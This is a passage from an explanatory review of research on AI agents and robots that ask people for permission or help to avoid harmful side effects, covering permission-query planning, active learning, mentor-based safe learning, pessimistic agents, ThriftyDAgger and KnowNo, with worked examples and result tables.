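A real office has far more features than these grids, and neither algorithm could examine all the plans. Zhang and colleagues rightly point out that their algorithms only choose a question, while the robot's safety depends on the policy it follows afterwards. A robot that takes shortcuts when choosing what to ask may ask about the wrong box, but it still won't move a box without permission. At worst, a robot that starts with a safe plan will miss a better one, and a robot that starts without a safe plan will end up asking about everything.

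This reply covers shortcuts in choosing the question, but not mistakes in the robot's beliefs about the world, because the final policy depends on the same beliefs. If the robot doesn't know that opening a door sets off an alarm, its careful plan can still set off the alarm. Both papers assume that the robot's model is complete and correct, and that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. The earlier evidence on world models gives little reason to expect a complete and correct model outside a simulation.

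*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes part of this assumption by letting the user and the robot have different models. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum and expects to walk through the city centre, unaware of the metro. Because the tourist believes every route passes through the centre, they have no reason to say they want to see it. The robot therefore looks for places that every route would pass through in some model the user might have, and asks whether the user cares about them.

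As in the 2020 paper, the method is designed to minimize the expected number of questions needed to produce a guaranteed plan or prove that none exists. In three of four kinds of simulated eight-by-eight grid, it needed about 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for asking about every candidate. In the fourth, the two methods needed the same number. Part of the planning took more than five minutes, and the researchers ran each configuration only three times. The work also addresses unstated goals rather than side effects, and the robot's own model must still be correct.

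The list of features is a more serious weakness. Like a novelty detector, the robot can't ask about a change that its description of the world leaves out, such as noise near a meeting. Even if it treats every unknown as forbidden, the guarantee covers only the features on its list.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes an agent that starts with no knowledge of side effects, instead of a list of free, locked and unknown features, and learns to predict whether an action will have no side effects, mild ones or severe ones. The agent sorts situations into groups and asks more about the groups where earlier answers proved it wrong. It can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, say which of two actions is safer or demonstrate a safe one. It chooses among these formats by weighing how much it has learned from each, the effort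 involved and the chance of getting an answer.

In four simulated settings, this agent caused the same amount of harm as agents using other methods of asking, or less, with the same query budget. In a city navigation task where some damage was unavoidable, avoiding harm raised the agent's average cost of reaching the goal to 49, compared with 36 for an agent that ignored side effects.

But this agent begins by assuming that every action is harmless, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' default, and it turns what it learns into a penalty that it weighs against the task. A badly chosen question can therefore leave a harmful action looking acceptable, so the reassuring reply about rough approximations no longer applies. The agent also still needs some description of the world. The vase-avoiding version learned from whether there was a vase and whether the floor was carpeted, so it could not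 have learned to protect anything else.

Both papers by Zhang and colleagues also treat permissions as independent, so the robot learns nothing about one box from an answer about another. People's preferences are rarely independent. Someone who doesn't want one box moved may well object to moving another, and the 2018 paper notes that if all boxes have the same status, the robot need only ask about one. Ignoring such links is safe, because the robot never assumes a permission it hasn't received, but it leads to unnecessary questions. It can also make the test of relevance too strict, since a feature that no route would change might still be worth asking about if the answer showed whether the robot may change several features that matter.

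Finally, the algorithms treat every yes from the user as correct, so a mistaken yes removes a feature's only protection. If each yes has a 5% chance of being wrong and a route needs two of them, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is wrong. An algorithm that took this into account would sometimes choose a slower route that relies on fewer permissions.

People can answer badly because they overlook what the question is about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robot arms that learn from demonstrations. A person giving a demonstration may keep a coffee cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot identifies which features the demonstrations taught poorly, then shows the person two possible movements that differ mainly in those features and tells them what to look at when choosing.

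In simulation, targeting the questions this way improved on standard preference learning by up to 30.8% with few questions. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped the robot learn what people wanted, and using both helped more. The answers concern how much weight to give each feature, not whether the robot may change it. Merker and colleagues also take the list of possible features as given.

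### One person, several agents

Zhang and colleagues left the case of one user overseeing several robots to future work. Wang and colleagues, whose model of a part-time approver appeared in the last section, have since studied a version of it in which agents need missing information. They prove that no method that scores each agent's question separately can always order the questions correctly, because the loss from answering one question first depends on which others are waiting.

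Their own method solves the problem exactly for every pair of tasks and uses the results to estimate how much the tasks delay one another. In simulations with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. Because tasks can delay one another, an agent that chooses its own questions perfectly may still be wrong to ask them now. Like the other methods, this one assumes the answers are correct.

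### Do language models find the relevant unknowns?

None of this shows whether the agents people use can tell a relevant unknown from an irrelevant one. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent received an incomplete description of the task and could question a simulated operator, modelled on the replies of 19 people, who knew the missing facts. The operator answered only specific questions, so the agent couldn't ask whether there was anything else it should know.

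The researchers used minimax regret to measure how much each missing fact mattered. For each possible plan, they calculated the loss compared with the best plan, both if the fact were true and if it were false, and took the larger loss. The minimax regret is the smallest of these losses across all plans. It is zero if the same plan is best either way, even when the fact affects the result. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the profit but didn't change the best recipe, so there was no point in asking about it.

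They then paired many of the facts that mattered with a "twin" that sounded just as important but didn't matter. In one task, an agent planned rides for two vehicles. The first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changed the best plan, but the second's 10:40 deadline did not.

This task also shows how much a fact's relevance depends on what else the agent knows. When the agent had only the written records, not knowing about the first vehicle's deadline could reduce the plan's value by 35%. Once the agent knew all the other missing facts, that possible loss fell to 0.7%. The possible loss from not knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides instead rose from 0% to 14%. Similarly, the boxes in Zhang and colleagues' office matter only if the robot may open the door.

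The four models Tang and colleagues tested were poor at asking about the facts that mattered. One asked almost no questions. Before submitting their first plan, the other three uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. On most of the largest tasks, there was no difference between the two rates. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, asked roughly 11 questions per task there and still learned only 37% of the relevant facts. Across all 43 tasks, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. Its plans were close to optimal when it received every fact at the start, so the impossible plans resulted from its failure to ask for the facts it needed.

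These were missing facts, not missing permissions, and an agent might find it easier to notice that it is about to delete a folder than to guess that a driver has to be back early. Still, telling the carpet from the third box requires the same skill of working out whether an answer would change the plan. The agents had an optimisation solver, so they could in principle have checked a suspected restriction by solving the problem with and without it, and asked only if the best plan changed.

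## How many questions does it take to learn what is acceptable?

The planning methods in the last section treat permissions as independent, so the agent learns nothing about one folder from an answer about another. An agent that works on the same server for months could do better by learning general rules from the answers. The number of answers it needs depends on how similar the effects are and on who chooses the cases that people judge.

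In *active learning*, the learner chooses which examples people label, whereas most machine learning uses examples that somebody has already collected, often at random. Suppose the colleague is happy to lose any cached results that she could recompute quickly enough. She has never put a number on this, but her limit is between 0 and 1,000 minutes, and the agent is trying to find it to within a minute, or 0.001 of the range. It first asks about a folder that took 500 minutes to compute. If she is happy to lose it, her limit is at least 500 minutes, so the agent asks about 750 minutes next. Each answer halves the range, so after 10 questions it is 1,000/2¹⁰ minutes wide, just under a minute.

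If the agent asked about folders at random, most of the answers would be useless. Once it knows she would accept 500 minutes, learning that she would also accept 200 adds nothing. To locate her limit precisely, it needs answers about one folder just below it and one just above. With *n* random folders, the nearest ones on either side of her limit are about 2,000/*n* minutes apart on average, so the agent would need about 2,000 random questions to find the limit as precisely as it could with 10 well-chosen ones. Finding it ten times more precisely would take three or four more well-chosen questions, or about 18,000 more random ones.

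This saving disappears when the effects are unrelated. Suppose the agent wants to know whether it may cause 20 unrelated effects, such as restarting the printer, renaming a shared folder and emptying a mailing list. In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer eliminates no more than half of the remaining possibilities, so distinguishing *N* possibilities takes at least log₂ *N* questions. The colleague's limit has about 1,000 possible values, which is why 10 questions are enough. But *n* unrelated effects have 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers, so the agent may need *n* questions, or 20 in this example.

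The agent can do better on average if people accept nearly everything. If each of the 20 effects is independently 99% likely to be acceptable, the single question "Do you mind any of these?" settles all 20 about 82% of the time, provided the person reads the whole list.

### Choosing cases, and missing the rare ones

Few rules about side effects can be expressed as a single number, so learners need more general ways to choose a question. One is *uncertainty sampling*, in which the learner asks about the case where its prediction is closest to 50–50. Another is to keep every hypothesis that fits the answers so far and ask only about cases where those hypotheses predict different answers. If the agent knows that the colleague's limit is between 437 and 500 minutes, every remaining hypothesis predicts that she would accept 200 minutes and refuse 800, so the agent has no reason to ask about either.

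The two methods can differ when a learner is confident and wrong. Suppose the agent has been asking about old folders of temporary results and is now 99% sure that all old folders are safe to delete. Under uncertainty sampling, it would have little reason to ask about an old folder that holds the only copy of somebody's measurements. A learner that looks for disagreement would ask, as long as one of the hypotheses that still fit the answers treats irreplaceable data differently. Nobody can list every hypothesis a large model could represent, so researchers usually compare a handful of trained models, like the ensemble in UNISafe, and these may all make the same mistake.

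Some exceptions are hard to find even with the right hypotheses. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 folders is irreplaceable and the agent can't tell which from the outside. Learning that a folder is expendable rules out only that folder, so finding the exception could take 999 questions. Ordinary active learning gains little from asking them, because it is designed to improve average accuracy, and a rule that says every folder is expendable is already 99.9% accurate. But an agent that deleted all 1,000 folders under this rule would destroy the irreplaceable one.

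Giving dangerous errors more weight would help, but the agent would first have to know which errors are dangerous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, suggest that ideas from active learning could help avoid irreparable harm, but they know of no results in that field that account for it.

### Admitting ignorance

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed a stricter standard in 2008, called "knows what it knows" learning. For each case, the learner must either give an answer or say it doesn't know. If it says it doesn't know, it then sees the right answer. With high probability, every answer it gives must be correct to within a set tolerance, and there must be a limit on how often it says it doesn't know. The learner doesn't choose the cases, which can arrive in any order.

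When there is a finite list of hypotheses and one of them is exactly right, the learner can answer whenever all the surviving hypotheses agree and admit ignorance otherwise. Each time it admits ignorance, the answer it receives eliminates at least one hypothesis, so *N* hypotheses lead to at most *N* − 1 admissions. If the colleague's limit is a whole number of minutes from 0 to 1,000, and her folders arrive in the order 1 minute, 2 minutes, 3 minutes and so on, each "yes" may eliminate only one possible limit, and the agent could ask 1,000 questions.

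A less cautious learner could guess by following the majority of the surviving hypotheses. It would make at most nine mistakes, because each one eliminates at least half of the hypotheses. A learner that must never be wrong can need 1,000 questions. With the penalties from the earlier cache example, 1 for a question and 100 for an unacceptable deletion, the total is 1,000 for asking and 900 for guessing, so guessing would be slightly better. If the penalty for a mistake were 10,000, asking would be far better.

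### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

In most theories of learning, an agent can make up for early mistakes by doing well later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it can't. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to no reward forever. If it can learn only by trying them, no algorithm can guarantee a good result, so it needs another source of information, such as a mentor who can show it what to do.

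The 2024 paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell works out when a mentor is enough. At each of *T* steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some chance *μ* of avoiding catastrophe, which means any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance is the product

*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_T.

If each action has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it across 1,000 actions is only 37%. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of steps, *T*, grows.

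They prove that both are possible under certain assumptions. The main one is *local generalization*, which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If *x* is the present situation and *x*′ an earlier one, the difference in safety is at most

*L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *L* is a constant. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it must be able to measure how far the present situation is from the ones it has asked about.

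The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A common measure of simplicity is *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which the class allows every possible combination of answers. A class of policies that each set a single limit, like the colleague's, has a VC dimension of 1, whereas a class that covers *n* unrelated effects has a VC dimension of *n*. The proof works for any finite VC dimension if the situations are somewhat spread out. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must be simple by a stricter measure.

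The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have. It asks the mentor on a small random share of steps and reduces the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong action. On other steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took the action this policy recommends. The agent takes that action if the situation is close enough, and otherwise asks the mentor. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much harm each mistake can do.

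The same paper proves that, without a restriction on the mentor's policy, any algorithm whose rate of asking falls to zero has worst-case regret approaching 1. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about another.

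Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1. Each wrong action adds, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. But an agent that has asked in very few sections must guess in the rest, and half a million wrong guesses reduce its chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 4 in a million. This is the same problem as with unrelated effects, but here the penalty for guessing is permanent.

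### How useful are these guarantees?

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, in settings where an action can permanently change what happens next. Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm with their guarantee against catastrophe must also come close to the mentor's reward. They acknowledge that their limits on regret and questions are "only barely sublinear" when a situation has many features. For *n* features, the number of questions grows roughly as

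*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)).

Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps (3%) for one feature and about 530,000 (53%) for ten. The rate eventually approaches zero, but few people would keep answering for that long.

Local generalization is also hard to satisfy on a server, where folders that look alike can differ greatly in value. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description would place such cases far apart. For example, if the risk of cancer rose sharply for spots above 3 millimetres, a good description of an X-ray would not treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as similar. This is reasonable, but the difficulty then becomes finding a good measure of distance, and their algorithm assumes it already has a perfect one.

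A test in a video game suggests that real detectors fall far short of that assumption. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask for help, and when it did, a mentor took over for the rest of the level. Two sophisticated ways of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level.

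Two simple rules did best: asking when the agent had no strong preference for any action, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut points out that the second works only because running to the wall does no harm, so an agent that has gone a long time without succeeding can still be rescued. A later rescue would not help with a side effect that happens on the first step.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor to ask and can only act or do nothing. Doing nothing is safe but teaches it nothing, while acting can be arbitrarily harmful in an unfamiliar situation. They prove that an agent that always acts the first time, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero. Their own algorithm acts only in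 situations close to a familiar one, where a mistake would do limited harm, and stops acting in any group of situations where the results are bad.

While the colleague is away, an agent on the server could similarly start by deleting only results that take a minute to recompute. But it would have to find out whether she minded. As the reports of file damage showed, some people never notice a loss, so the agent could mistake her silence for acceptance.

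### Pessimism about anything new

An agent can also become cautious by assuming the worst. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability it gives each one as it learns. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold *β*. It then compares plans by how well each would do under the least favourable of those models, and chooses the best.

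Suppose the server agent assigns 90% probability to a model in which nobody needs old caches, and 8% to one in which somebody does. Deleting the cache is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while compressing the archive is worth 0.6 in both. If *β* is 85%, only the first model counts and the agent deletes the cache. If *β* is 95%, both models count, so deletion is worth only 0.1 in the worst case and the agent compresses the archive instead.

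An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it sometimes hands control to a mentor. It picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The agent lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

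Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that, for any event that is not too complex to describe, a high enough *β* ensures that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. This result is attractive for unfamiliar side effects because the designers don't have to define the event or even think of it.

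However, the result protects only against events that have never happened. If the mentor once deleted a colleague's cache with her permission, deleting a colleague's cache has a precedent. Deleting one *without* permission still has none, but that is a more complex event, and protecting against more complex events requires a higher *β*. The work's first author, michaelcohen (2020), wrote in a forum post that the agent is "definitely not tractable". He was also unsure how useful it would be at a level of pessimism that made it safe.

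*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves a similar effect more simply. The agent's real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward as low as −*L* is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the best plan the agent can find has an expected value of −1 or less. If *L* is 100, this happens when the agent thinks even its best plan has about a 2% chance of leading to the worst reward permanently.

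The mentor also takes over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn better strategies. Ebtekar and Cohen prove how quickly the agent's performance catches up with the best mentor's, which the earlier paper did not do. They also prove that only a mentor will trigger simple events that have never happened before.

But the mentor's share of the work falls slowly. At step *t*, the chance that the mentor takes over at random is *t*^(−1/3), which is 1% after a million steps, and each takeover lasts for ln *t* / (6(1 − *γ*)) steps. The discount factor *γ* is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. If *γ* is 0.99, each takeover at that point lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor would still be in control most of the time. Like the other guarantees, this one is more informative about what is possible in the long run than about how much help an agent would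 need in its first month.

### What kind of answer should people give?

In these theories the mentor demonstrates an action, but people can teach an agent about side effects in other ways. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) compared random queries with several alternatives. The agent knows how to do its task but starts with no knowledge of side effects, and it learns a penalty for each action from the feedback.

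| Feedback | What the agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for a randomly chosen action | People can rarely put a number on harm |
| Approval | A yes or no for a randomly chosen action | Every refused action gets the same penalty |
| Corrections | A better action whenever a person stops it | It learns only about situations it reaches |
| Demonstrations | Examples of a person doing the task | It treats every difference from its own plan as harmful |
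| Exploration | The penalty after trying an action | It may cause the harm in order to learn about it |

The researchers tested these methods on a simulated vehicle crossing a 15-by-15 grid with puddles. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which carries a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Learning from feedback significantly reduced side effects. The agent had little to learn because the penalty depended on its speed, whether there was a puddle and whether there was a pedestrian, which gives only eight combinations. Learning about each of the grid's 225 squares separately would have required many more answers.

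Approval also depends on how strict the person is. Saisubramanian and colleagues included a lenient version in which the person refused only actions with severe side effects. An agent taught by such a person would learn that splashing an empty pavement is fine, even if the person just thought it too minor to mention.

Once the agent has learned the penalties, it minimises side effects while keeping any loss in task performance within a set allowance. A fast move costs 1 and a slow move costs 2, so slowing down for four puddles adds 4 to the trip's cost. If the allowance is at least 4, the agent can avoid splashing anyone. If it is smaller, the agent will still drive through some puddles at speed.

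### Answers that reveal something new

All the question counts so far assume that the agent can already represent the right rule. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, study what happens when it can't. In their example, an agent prescribes a drug and a senior pharmacologist objects because the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. The agent had no concept of this trait, so it couldn't have asked about it or given it even a small probability. The objection corrects the prescription and adds the trait to the agent's model as a new factor.

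The agent learns from its own experience and from an expert, who steps in only when the agent has been doing badly and hasn't had advice for a while. The expert might say that a different action would have been better in the last step, without listing everything relevant. The agent first interprets this advice using the factors it knows. If the expert later recommends the opposite in a situation that looks identical to the agent, it can infer that the two situations differ in some factor it doesn't know about.

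Innes and Lascarides prove that their agent eventually behaves almost optimally, even if it starts out unaware of factors that are critical to success. In their experiments, it learned faster when it kept what it already knew after each discovery instead of starting again. But they assume an expert who knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake. The agent also learns over repeated attempts, sometimes acting at random, so it may cause serious harm before anyone explains what it missed.

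On the server, the colleague might refuse to let the agent delete her cache because her funder requires her to keep all results for five years. If the agent had recorded only the size, age and owner of each folder, it might conclude from a plain "no" that she is protective of large folders. If she gave her reason, the agent would learn of a rule that could apply to everyone with the same funder, including people who had agreed to a deletion without remembering the rule. The agent would then have to find out which other folders the rule covers, and it might need to reopen questions it had treated as settled.

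## What happened when robots were built to ask for help?

The mentors in the last section were always available and never minded questions. Robotics researchers have tried similar setups with real people, who have other work to do and take time to respond. The experiments therefore measure the drawbacks of asking as well as the benefits.

Most of this work uses *imitation learning*, in which a robot learns a policy by copying a person's demonstrations. The policy works well in situations close to the demonstrated ones, but small errors can lead the robot into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. A person can then take over, steer the robot out of trouble and hand control back. The robot can also learn from the correction.

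Methods differ in whether the person or the robot decides when the person takes over. In *human-gated* methods, the person watches the robot and steps in when they see trouble. In *robot-gated* methods, the robot requests help, and the person can do something else in the meantime. A watching person may notice problems that the robot can't detect, including side effects. But watching takes up all of that person's time and becomes very hard with several robots. Before giving control back, the person also has to guess how the robot will behave. A robot that requests help avoids these difficulties, but the person hears only about the problems it detects.

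### How much does a request cost?

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define *supervisor burden* as the time a person spends switching to and from the robot plus the time spent controlling it. For *n* interventions, this comes to

*n* × (2*L* + *a*),

where *L* is the delay each time control changes hands and *a* is the average number of actions the person takes per intervention. The unit of time is one action. The delay includes stopping other work, getting to the controls and working out what has gone wrong.

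Suppose a person takes 20 actions in total. If they take over ten times for two actions each, the burden is 20*L* + 20, where *L* is the delay. If they take over twice for ten actions each, it is 4*L* + 20. With a delay of 5, the burden is 120 in the first case and 40 in the second.

An earlier method, SafeDAgger, predicted how much the robot's next action would differ from the person's, and switched control whenever the prediction crossed a single threshold. Near the threshold, control could pass back and forth repeatedly. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds, much as a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The robot asks for help when the predicted difference is large, but takes control back only when the difference is much smaller. While the person is in control, the robot doesn't need a prediction, because it can compare its proposed action with what the person is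 doing.

Hoque and colleagues tested both methods on a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. In ten trials, SafeDAgger succeeded twice, with 53 switches of control and 34 human actions. LazyDAgger succeeded eight times, with 21 switches and 43 human actions. Despite the extra actions, LazyDAgger placed less total burden on people as long as each switch took more than about 0.28 times as long as one action. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not ask for help even though its actions differed greatly from what the person would have done.

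Switching matters even more for questions about side effects, because answering yes or no takes almost no time. If an agent asks about 12 folders one at a time, and the delay is 5, the burden is 12 × (10 + 1), or 132. If it asks about all 12 at once, the burden is 10 + 12, or 22. An agent should therefore ask its questions together, as long as it can do other work while it waits.

### New situations and risky ones

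The same group's next method, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), had the robot request help when its situation was unfamiliar or when it seemed likely to fail.

To measure novelty, they trained several policies on different random samples of the demonstrations. In any given state, each policy proposes an action, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction. The novelty score is the variance of the proposals, averaged over the parts of the action. If three policies would all move the gripper 1 centimetre to the right, the variance is 0. If they would move it −3, 1 and 5 centimetres, the variance is about 10.7. UNISafe, described earlier, also measures disagreement within an ensemble, but its models predict what will happen instead of proposing actions.

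Novelty misses tasks that are familiar but difficult. A robot that threads a ring over a peg may have seen the ring jam against the peg many times and still be bad at freeing it. ThriftyDAgger therefore also estimates risk as

1 − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates how likely the robot is to reach its goal after taking action *a* in state *s*. The estimate also discounts successes that take longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain success 50 steps away has a *Q* of only 0.61, so the "risk" is 0.39 even though the robot cannot fail. The score is not really a probability of failure, but ThriftyDAgger only uses it to rank states from safest to riskiest.

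The person chooses a query budget, which is the share of steps on which the robot should ask for help. With a budget of 1% and 10,000 states visited so far, the robot sets its novelty threshold so that 100 of those states score above it, and does the same for risk. The robot asks for help if either score exceeds its threshold. Because there are two thresholds, the robot can ask on nearly twice the budgeted share of steps. In one test with a 1% budget, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The robot takes control back when its proposed actions are close to the person's and its risk is below the median.

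These thresholds are easy to set, but they reflect how much time the person has rather than how dangerous the work is. A robot that has been in danger on 3% of its steps would still aim to ask for help on only about 1% of steps. If it moves to an unfamiliar building, many more states may exceed the thresholds, and it will then ask more often than its target.

Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the budget at night, when fewer people are available. That could be reasonable for a robot that might drop a ring, but if a side effect needs somebody's permission, having nobody to ask is a reason to wait.

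### What did the experiments find?

The researchers mainly used a simulated version of the ring-and-peg task, and training started from 30 human demonstrations. They then tested each robot 100 times without help, and tested those trained with interactive methods another 20 times with help available.

| Method | Successes without help | Successes with help | Human actions per training attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
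| Demonstrations only | 24 of 100 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 13.2 |
| Person decides when to step in | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |

Removing either signal reduced the successes without help from 73 to 49, so novelty and risk seem to identify different problems. Hoque and colleagues also conclude that the moments when the robot chose to ask were at least as informative as those a person chose. That comparison is less convincing, because ThriftyDAgger received more than twice as many human actions per attempt as the human-gated method. These averages cover only successful attempts. More help did not by itself lead to more successes, though. The version with only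 the risk signal received 35 human actions per attempt and did no better than the version with only the novelty signal, which received 8.

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With the human-gated method, they watched the robots continuously instead.

| Method | Interventions | Robot tasks completed | Pairs of cards found |
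|---|---|---|---|
| Person watches | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The robots completed 80% more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best method, and participants found 58% more pairs. They also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods.

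Having a robot ask for help is better than having a supervisor watch it only if the robot asks selectively. SafeDAgger's robots interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger's and completed fewer tasks than robots whose supervisors watched them. The study had ten participants and one short task, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences between the methods were large.

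A surgical robot had to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. Without help, it succeeded in 12 of 15 trials after training with ThriftyDAgger, 10 of 15 after training with the human-gated method, and none after training on demonstrations alone. With help available, both interactive methods succeeded every time and needed an average of 0.4 interventions per trial. The two-trial difference without help could easily be chance, so the two methods look about equally good on this task.

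### Asking when several plans remain

ThriftyDAgger's robot gets help by handing over its controls, but a robot that plans in words can ask much less of a person. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the KnowNo system asks a person to choose between plans when it can't narrow them down to one.

Someone might tell a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then estimates how likely each option is to be right, and KnowNo discards every option whose estimate is below a cutoff. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

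The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, the technique that earlier set a threshold for unfamiliar clean-up commands. The researchers collect example cases and label the right option in each. The score for a case is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. The threshold formula is the same as before, but the tolerated error is now the share of new cases in which the right option is left out.

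With 400 cases and a 10% error target, (400 + 1) × 0.9 is 360.9, which rounds up to 361. The cutoff therefore comes from the 361st-lowest of the 400 scores, the 361/400 quantile.

Suppose that score is 0.8. KnowNo then keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − 0.8, or 20%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both options remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 85% and 10%, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

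This works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the old ones. With 400 old scores there are 401 possible positions, and 361 of them are at or below the threshold. The chance that the right option survives is therefore at least 361/401, or just over 90%. This is an average over all the sets of 400 examples the researchers might have collected. To be 99% sure that the target holds for their particular set, Ren and colleagues use a stricter threshold, which would be around the 374th score in this example.

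This guarantee is more useful than the one for the clean-up commands, which limited only false alarms. KnowNo's examples include the right answers, so it can limit how often the robot discards the right plan. It does not limit how many questions the robot asks. With GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E, KnowNo still met its target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. Labelling 400 examples took only about 1.5 hours for one-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

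### How much help did KnowNo save?

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, most likely first, until their combined probability reaches a target. They tuned the simpler method so that both should choose the right plan equally often.

| Task | Method | Tasks completed | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table | KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps |
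| | Simpler method | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 38% | Never |
| One-step kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler method | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 51% | Never |

Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced the need for help by 10% to 24%, but the robot still asked at least one question in 92% of the food-sorting trials and in two-thirds of the kitchen tasks. The researchers deliberately made many of these tasks ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen might ask less often. Still, a person who had to answer this many questions might prefer to do the sorting themselves.

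The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the target was 85% and the robot chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials, but it completed the task in only 76% because its arm sometimes failed to carry it out. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person always answers correctly and that the text given to the language model describes everything relevant. If the description leaves out the bowl's material, the model can't take that into account.

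### When new cases are unlike the old ones

The 361-out-of-401 argument fails if new cases come from a different source than the calibration cases, as unfamiliar side effects often do. A robot calibrated on 400 kitchen tasks has no guarantee in a workshop, where the model may assign the right plan a very low probability.

A good average can also include poor results on rare cases. Suppose 5% of cases are unusual, and KnowNo keeps the right plan among its options in only 20% of them. If it keeps the right plan in about 94% of ordinary cases, the overall rate is still 90%. KnowNo would meet its target while failing on most of the unusual cases, and it might not ask for help with them, because the only plan it keeps may be one it is confident in but that is wrong. If the robot then moved to a place where half the cases were unusual, the overall rate would fall to about 57%.

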